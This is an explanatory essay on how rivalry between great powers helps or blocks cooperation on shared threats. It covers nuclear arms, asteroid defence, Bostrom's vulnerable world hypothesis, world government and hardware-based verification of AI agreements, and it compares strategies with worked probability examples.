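Rivalry helps when a state can win only by producing the shared benefit. A prisoner's dilemma between two states shows why. The first row of the table gives the payoffs without rivalry. In the other two rows the states are rivals, so the state that is ahead gains an extra 2 and the other loses 2. If both make the same choice, neither is ahead.

| | Both contribute | One contributes alone | Neither contributes |
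|---|---|---|---|
| No rivalry | 2 each | It gets 0, the other 3 | 1 each |
| Contributing puts a state ahead | 2 each | It gets 2, the other 1 | 1 each |
| Not contributing puts a state ahead | 2 each | It gets −2, the other 5 | 1 each |

In the second row each state does better by contributing, whatever the other does. In the third, the temptation not to contribute is stronger than without rivalry. The two states care equally about winning in both rows. For rivalry to solve the dilemma, being ahead also has to be worth more than 1, which is what a state gives up by contributing.

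Smallpox eradication came close to the second row, since both superpowers wanted credit for helping poor countries and could earn it only by supplying vaccine and staff. Asteroid defence could also come close. NASA changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022, China has planned a similar test, and whichever country learns to deflect asteroids reliably will protect the other. A nuclear arms race belongs in the third row, because a state gets ahead by building the weapons that create the danger. A race to build advanced AI also belongs there if the developer that takes the fewest precautions wins, but it would move towards the second row if customers and governments bought only from developers that could show their systems were safe.

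The solar race falls between the two rows. A country can win it by selling panels, but the shared benefit comes only when somebody uses them to burn less coal, oil or gas.

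## Ending the rivalry or working around it

Competition between countries helped make solar panels cheap, but it gives a state no reason to limit a weapon or an AI system that would give it an advantage. To address these threats, states could try to reduce their rivalry, accept an authority above themselves, or make narrow deals that can last while the rivalry continues.

### Reducing the rivalry

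The most modest approach is to keep crises from escalating. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* recounts how an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace near the North Pole during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the United States sent nuclear-armed fighters to protect it. The pilot left Soviet airspace before the fighters met, but Nikita Khrushchev wrote to John F. Kennedy to ask whether the flight was a provocation. The two leaders had no direct line at the time. A hotline can help prevent a war that neither side wants, though it doesn't remove their reasons for competing.

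When official channels close, scientists, businesspeople and other private citizens from rival countries can still meet to discuss shared problems, a practice known as Track II diplomacy. Such meetings contributed to the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, which advises donors, found that this work received little money and described it as highly promising. Arms control treaties that limit weapons useful for a surprise attack give each side less to fear, so they can ease the security dilemma as well as reduce the damage a war would do.

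Lewis-Jones wants the great powers to adopt common security, an idea that an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme put forward in 1982. Under common security, a state seeks safety together with its adversaries because neither can be safe while the other is afraid, whereas an alliance such as NATO protects its members against outsiders. In the version Lewis-Jones takes from the political scientist Thomas Doyle, the great powers would recognise one another's equal right to survival, security and sovereignty. They would keep their leading positions but give up nuclear weapons.

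Lewis-Jones cites a war game about Taiwan in which three of 15 rounds ended in a large nuclear exchange, with hundreds of millions of casualties. Lewis-Jones argues that states accept such dangers because nuclear weapons give them ontological security, a stable sense of who they are, which even a hostile relationship can provide if it is familiar. Lewis-Jones infers that states that rely on deterrence cannot be putting survival first, since deterrence could destroy them.

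A government that thinks deterrence has a 10 per cent chance of failing might still keep its weapons purely to survive, if it thinks a rival would be 20 per cent likely to attack once it disarmed. If identity is the main obstacle to disarmament, leaders could begin by changing how they describe their country. If the main obstacle is fear, they would need proof that the other side was disarming too, which the rivalry makes hard to get.

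Founders Pledge estimated the chance of a war at least as large as the Second World War at about one in three over the next hundred years. It then compared five ways in which great-power tension could lead to an existential catastrophe: a failure to cooperate on other threats, a technological disaster, nuclear war, permanent totalitarian rule, and a second disaster striking a world already weakened by war. Most of the estimated risk came from the first two, neither of which requires any fighting, so a hotline meant to prevent war would leave much of the risk in place.

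80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, put the chance that a great-power war this century seriously damages humanity's long-term future at between 0.05 and 2 per cent, a 40-fold range. The estimate leaves out the harm that rivalry does by preventing cooperation. Stephen Clare worked on both this estimate and the Founders Pledge report, so the two are not independent.

Founders Pledge and 80,000 Hours both doubted that outsiders could do much about the rivalry. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* called this its biggest concern, because states have strong incentives to compete and some people within them benefit from encouraging competition. Founders Pledge was also unsure how large some effects of competition are, and in some cases whether they raise or lower the risk. 80,000 Hours guessed that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount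 is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as an engineered pandemic, by the same amount. Since lower tension would reduce about five risks at once, its very rough calculation was that working on the rivalry would do at most half as much good as working on one specific risk.

Reducing hostility far enough might make rival states more careful, even if they remain rivals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that must decide whether to use a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, if the competitors are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind does not use the technology unless it catches up.

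### An authority above states

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people would have wanted to use one, and no government could have stopped them all.

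The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom called its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

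- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

If a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every country would have to prevent its own residents from doing so, and one government that refused, perhaps out of respect for privacy, would endanger everyone. Bostrom concluded that some threats would require both extremely effective policing within countries and a global authority able to compel states. That authority could also stop states from using a weapon that rewarded whoever struck first.

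Waiting until the danger is obvious might not work, because international agreements can take decades and a new technology might leave only days to respond. Nuclear war has been an obvious danger since the 1950s, and governments could have saved trillions of dollars by getting rid of most of their nuclear weapons, but they still have thousands. Bostrom argued that nobody should be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, though he did not claim that it is true.

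A year earlier, the American law professor Craig Lerner had made a case against global governance in *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2018). He argued that people who work in a single institution tend to converge on the same ideas, that institutions rarely reward dissent, and that competing countries are more likely to try different solutions. If ten independent teams each have a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Lerner thought these odds were much better than if all ten worked as one group.

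The teams have to be independent. Each joint in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets had more than one rubber seal, but cold weather affected them all in the same way. Countries whose scientists read the same journals may also make the same mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that one success is enough. That is true of finding a vaccine or deflecting an asteroid, but preventing the release of a deadly virus is a weakest-link problem, in which every country must succeed. If each of ten countries has a 90 per cent chance of preventing a release, the chance that all ten succeed is 35 per cent. If a common authority raised each country's chance to 99 per cent, that figure would rise to 90 per cent. Lerner's argument therefore supports competition in research more than it supports letting each country set its own safety rules. Competition in research could coexist with a common authority,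 which could enforce a ban on dangerous experiments and leave other research alone.

Lerner also argued that national governments act more decisively because they answer to a defined group of voters, and offered the Manhattan Project as an example. The example fits poorly because most members of Congress did not know what they were funding, and the project created nuclear weapons, which are themselves a source of catastrophic risk. NASA's search for dangerous asteroids is a better example, because Congress funds and oversees it openly. But a government's accountability to its own citizens does little to protect foreigners, who cannot vote against it if it endangers them. The argument also does not apply to China or Russia, where voters cannot readily remove their leaders.

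The most serious objection is that a world government could become a tyranny, so a remedy for one existential risk could create another. People living under a dictatorship today may be able to flee, compare their country with others or hope that foreign pressure will weaken the regime. Under a worldwide dictatorship they could do none of these things, and modern surveillance might make it very hard to overthrow. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that, if the number of countries did not fall, there was a 0.1 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government arising in the next thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. If the number fell to one, his guess was 25 per cent.

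Bostrom accepted that a harmful ideology or interest group might capture a world government and prevent any later reform. The authority his argument calls for would be narrower than a full world state. It would prevent war between great powers, control the most dangerous technologies and manage the worst shared threats, but need not run trade or taxation. These limits might not hold, because an authority strong enough to disarm the United States or China could also ignore its own constitution. Bostrom noted that one dominant superpower could also satisfy the hypothesis, which would worry everyone outside that superpower.

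Supporters of global authority disagree about how much of it is necessary. According to Lewis-Jones, Campbell Craig thinks only a world state with a monopoly on weapons of war could end the nuclear danger, and that the great powers would have to create it by compromise before a nuclear war. Daniel Deudney argues that the great powers could instead bind one another through deep, verified arms cuts. He thinks states are far more likely to agree to such cuts than to give a central body decisive military power.

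World government by agreement would also be hard to achieve while the rivalry lasts. Even the Baruch Plan, which covered only atomic energy, failed because neither superpower would take the risks the other required. Governments that trusted each other enough to hand over their weapons would already have overcome most of their rivalry, so world government is more plausible as a result of better relations than as a substitute for them.

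Bostrom also described partial protections that don't require a world government. For example, laboratories could order synthetic DNA from a few closely monitored companies instead of making it on their own machines. Governments could each require this at home and agree on common rules for screening orders.

### Deals that rivals can check

A limit on AI development is harder to verify than a limit on missiles, because software is easy to copy and hide. But training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and come from a few factories. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore start with the hardware. In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues sorted ten methods by how much cooperation they need from the country under inspection. The table gives examples from each category.

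| Kind of check | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| From outside, using satellites, energy data and trade records | Large data centres that a country has not declared | It cannot show what the chips are computing. |
| With the country's permission, through inspections and interviews | Undeclared chips and forbidden projects | The country may refuse access to protect its secrets. |
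| Through the chips themselves | Whether and how developers used them to train a large model | Both sides must trust the hardware. |

A data centre that answers users' questions can look the same from space as one that is training a new model. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell them apart:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps records of the training that produced the model, and inspectors check that these match the fingerprints.
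3. Governments track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can secretly collect enough of them for a large training run.

Inspectors could detect a violation by checking a random sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspecting any one of those 10,000 would expose the run, checking 300 chips at random gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding it. But if better methods cut the number of chips needed to train the same model by two-thirds each year, the run would need only about 1,100 chips two years later. Checking 300 chips would then give a 28 per cent chance of finding the run, and inspectors would need to check about 2,700 to get back to 95 per cent. Any limit based on chips would therefore need regular revision.

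Even a perfect check of registered chips would miss unregistered ones. Tracking chips is easiest while a few companies outside China make nearly all the most advanced ones, and it will become harder as China's chip industry grows. Small training runs may escape notice. A developer could also make an existing model more dangerous after training, for example by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem.

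The checks would also have to protect secrets to avoid the trade-off between transparency and security. One option is to rerun a randomly chosen part of the training on computers that both sides have examined. The computers would report only whether the result matched the developer's records, so inspectors would never see the model or its data. The missile sensor used under the INF Treaty worked on a similar principle.

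Both governments would still have to believe that the equipment did only what they had agreed. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. American officials would probably be just as suspicious of a monitoring device made in China. The two countries might do better to design one together, openly enough for each to test it for hidden functions.

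The United States and China have not yet agreed on any limit that would need verification. But verification takes years to develop, so governments that waited for an agreement before starting would at first have no way to enforce it.

### Safety research that rivals could share

Sharing research is easier than accepting limits, but some safety work would also help a rival catch up. In 2025 Ben Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of safety work the United States and China could safely do together. They considered whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give one side a chance to harm the other. They found that verification methods and shared protocols, such as common procedures for managing risk, were the most suitable.

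Nuclear weapons provide a precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival. In 1962 a Pentagon official publicly described electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. These locks make unauthorised use less likely without making the weapons more powerful.

Few AI safety methods can be cleanly separated from capabilities that a rival or an attacker could use. Training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. Tests for whether a model can help design a biological weapon could guide someone who wanted to build one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe plans at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to use advanced AI for safety work, including an automated safety researcher. Such a system might also speed up the development of more powerful models, so a government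 trying to stay ahead would be reluctant to share it. It could more easily share the system's research results.

### When reducing the rivalry is the better choice

The choice between trying to end a rivalry and working around it depends on how much the same effort would raise the chance of cooperation in each case. Suppose rivals have a 20 per cent chance of cooperating on a threat, and would have a 50 per cent chance if their rivalry ended. An effort with a 10 per cent chance of ending the rivalry raises the overall chance of cooperation to 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 20, or 23 per cent, a gain of 3 percentage points. If the same effort spent on a narrow deal raises the chance from 20 to 25 per cent, it gains 5 points, so the narrow deal is the better choice.

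Ending the rivalry would be worth 30 points, so the two strategies break even if trying to end it raises the chance that it ends by 5/30, or about 17 percentage points. This excludes any chance that the rivalry would have ended anyway.

Reducing the rivalry would also make war less likely. 80,000 Hours put the chance of a war between great powers before 2050 at about 30 per cent. Suppose that ending the rivalry would cut this to 10 per cent. If a war would do as much harm as a failure to cooperate, the full 20-point reduction counts, which brings the value of ending the rivalry to 50 points. A 10 per cent chance of ending it is then worth 5 points, the same as direct work. But the forecast counts any war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, and most such wars would do much less harm than, say, an engineered pandemic. If the average war did a quarter as much harm, the 10 per cent chance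 would be worth 3.5 points.

A short deadline has the opposite effect. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in five years, while the 10 per cent chance of ending the rivalry is spread evenly over twenty years. Only a quarter of that chance falls before the deadline, so the gain shrinks from 3 points to 0.75. Narrow deals can also be slow. START I took almost a decade to negotiate.

| Assumption | Gain from trying to end the rivalry | Gain from direct work | Break-even chance of ending the rivalry |
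|---|---|---|---|
| One threat, ignoring war | 3 | 5 | 17% |
| War does a quarter as much harm as failing to cooperate | 3.5 | 5 | 14% |
| War does as much harm as failing to cooperate | 5 | 5 | 10% |
| Two equal threats, with direct work on only one | 6 | 5 | 8% |
| The threat arrives in five years | 0.75 | 5 | 67% over twenty years |
| It arrives in five years and half of the extra deals come too late | 0.75 | 2.5 | 33% over twenty years |

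The case for reducing the rivalry is strongest if the rivalry blocks cooperation on several threats and there is plenty of time. Better relations between the United States and China might help with both AI and climate change, while work on verifying AI agreements does little for the climate.

The 10 per cent chance is probably too high. The Cold War lasted more than four decades and ended largely because of changes inside the Soviet Union, which no foreign programme could have counted on. If an effort raised the chance of ending a rivalry by only 1 percentage point, it would add 0.3 points to the chance of a deal in the first row of the table. Founders Pledge also warned that attempts to improve relations can backfire. But the figure for direct work is just as uncertain. If direct work raised the chance of a deal from 20 to only 22 per cent, the break-even chance in the first row would fall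 from one in six to one in fifteen.

Governments can pursue both strategies at once. In the example, doing both would raise the chance of cooperation to 27.5 per cent, a gain of 7.5 points, which is almost the sum of the two separate gains. But some policies help one strategy and hinder the other. American export controls make it easier to track advanced chips, but they also encourage China to make its own, which foreign inspectors would find harder to count.
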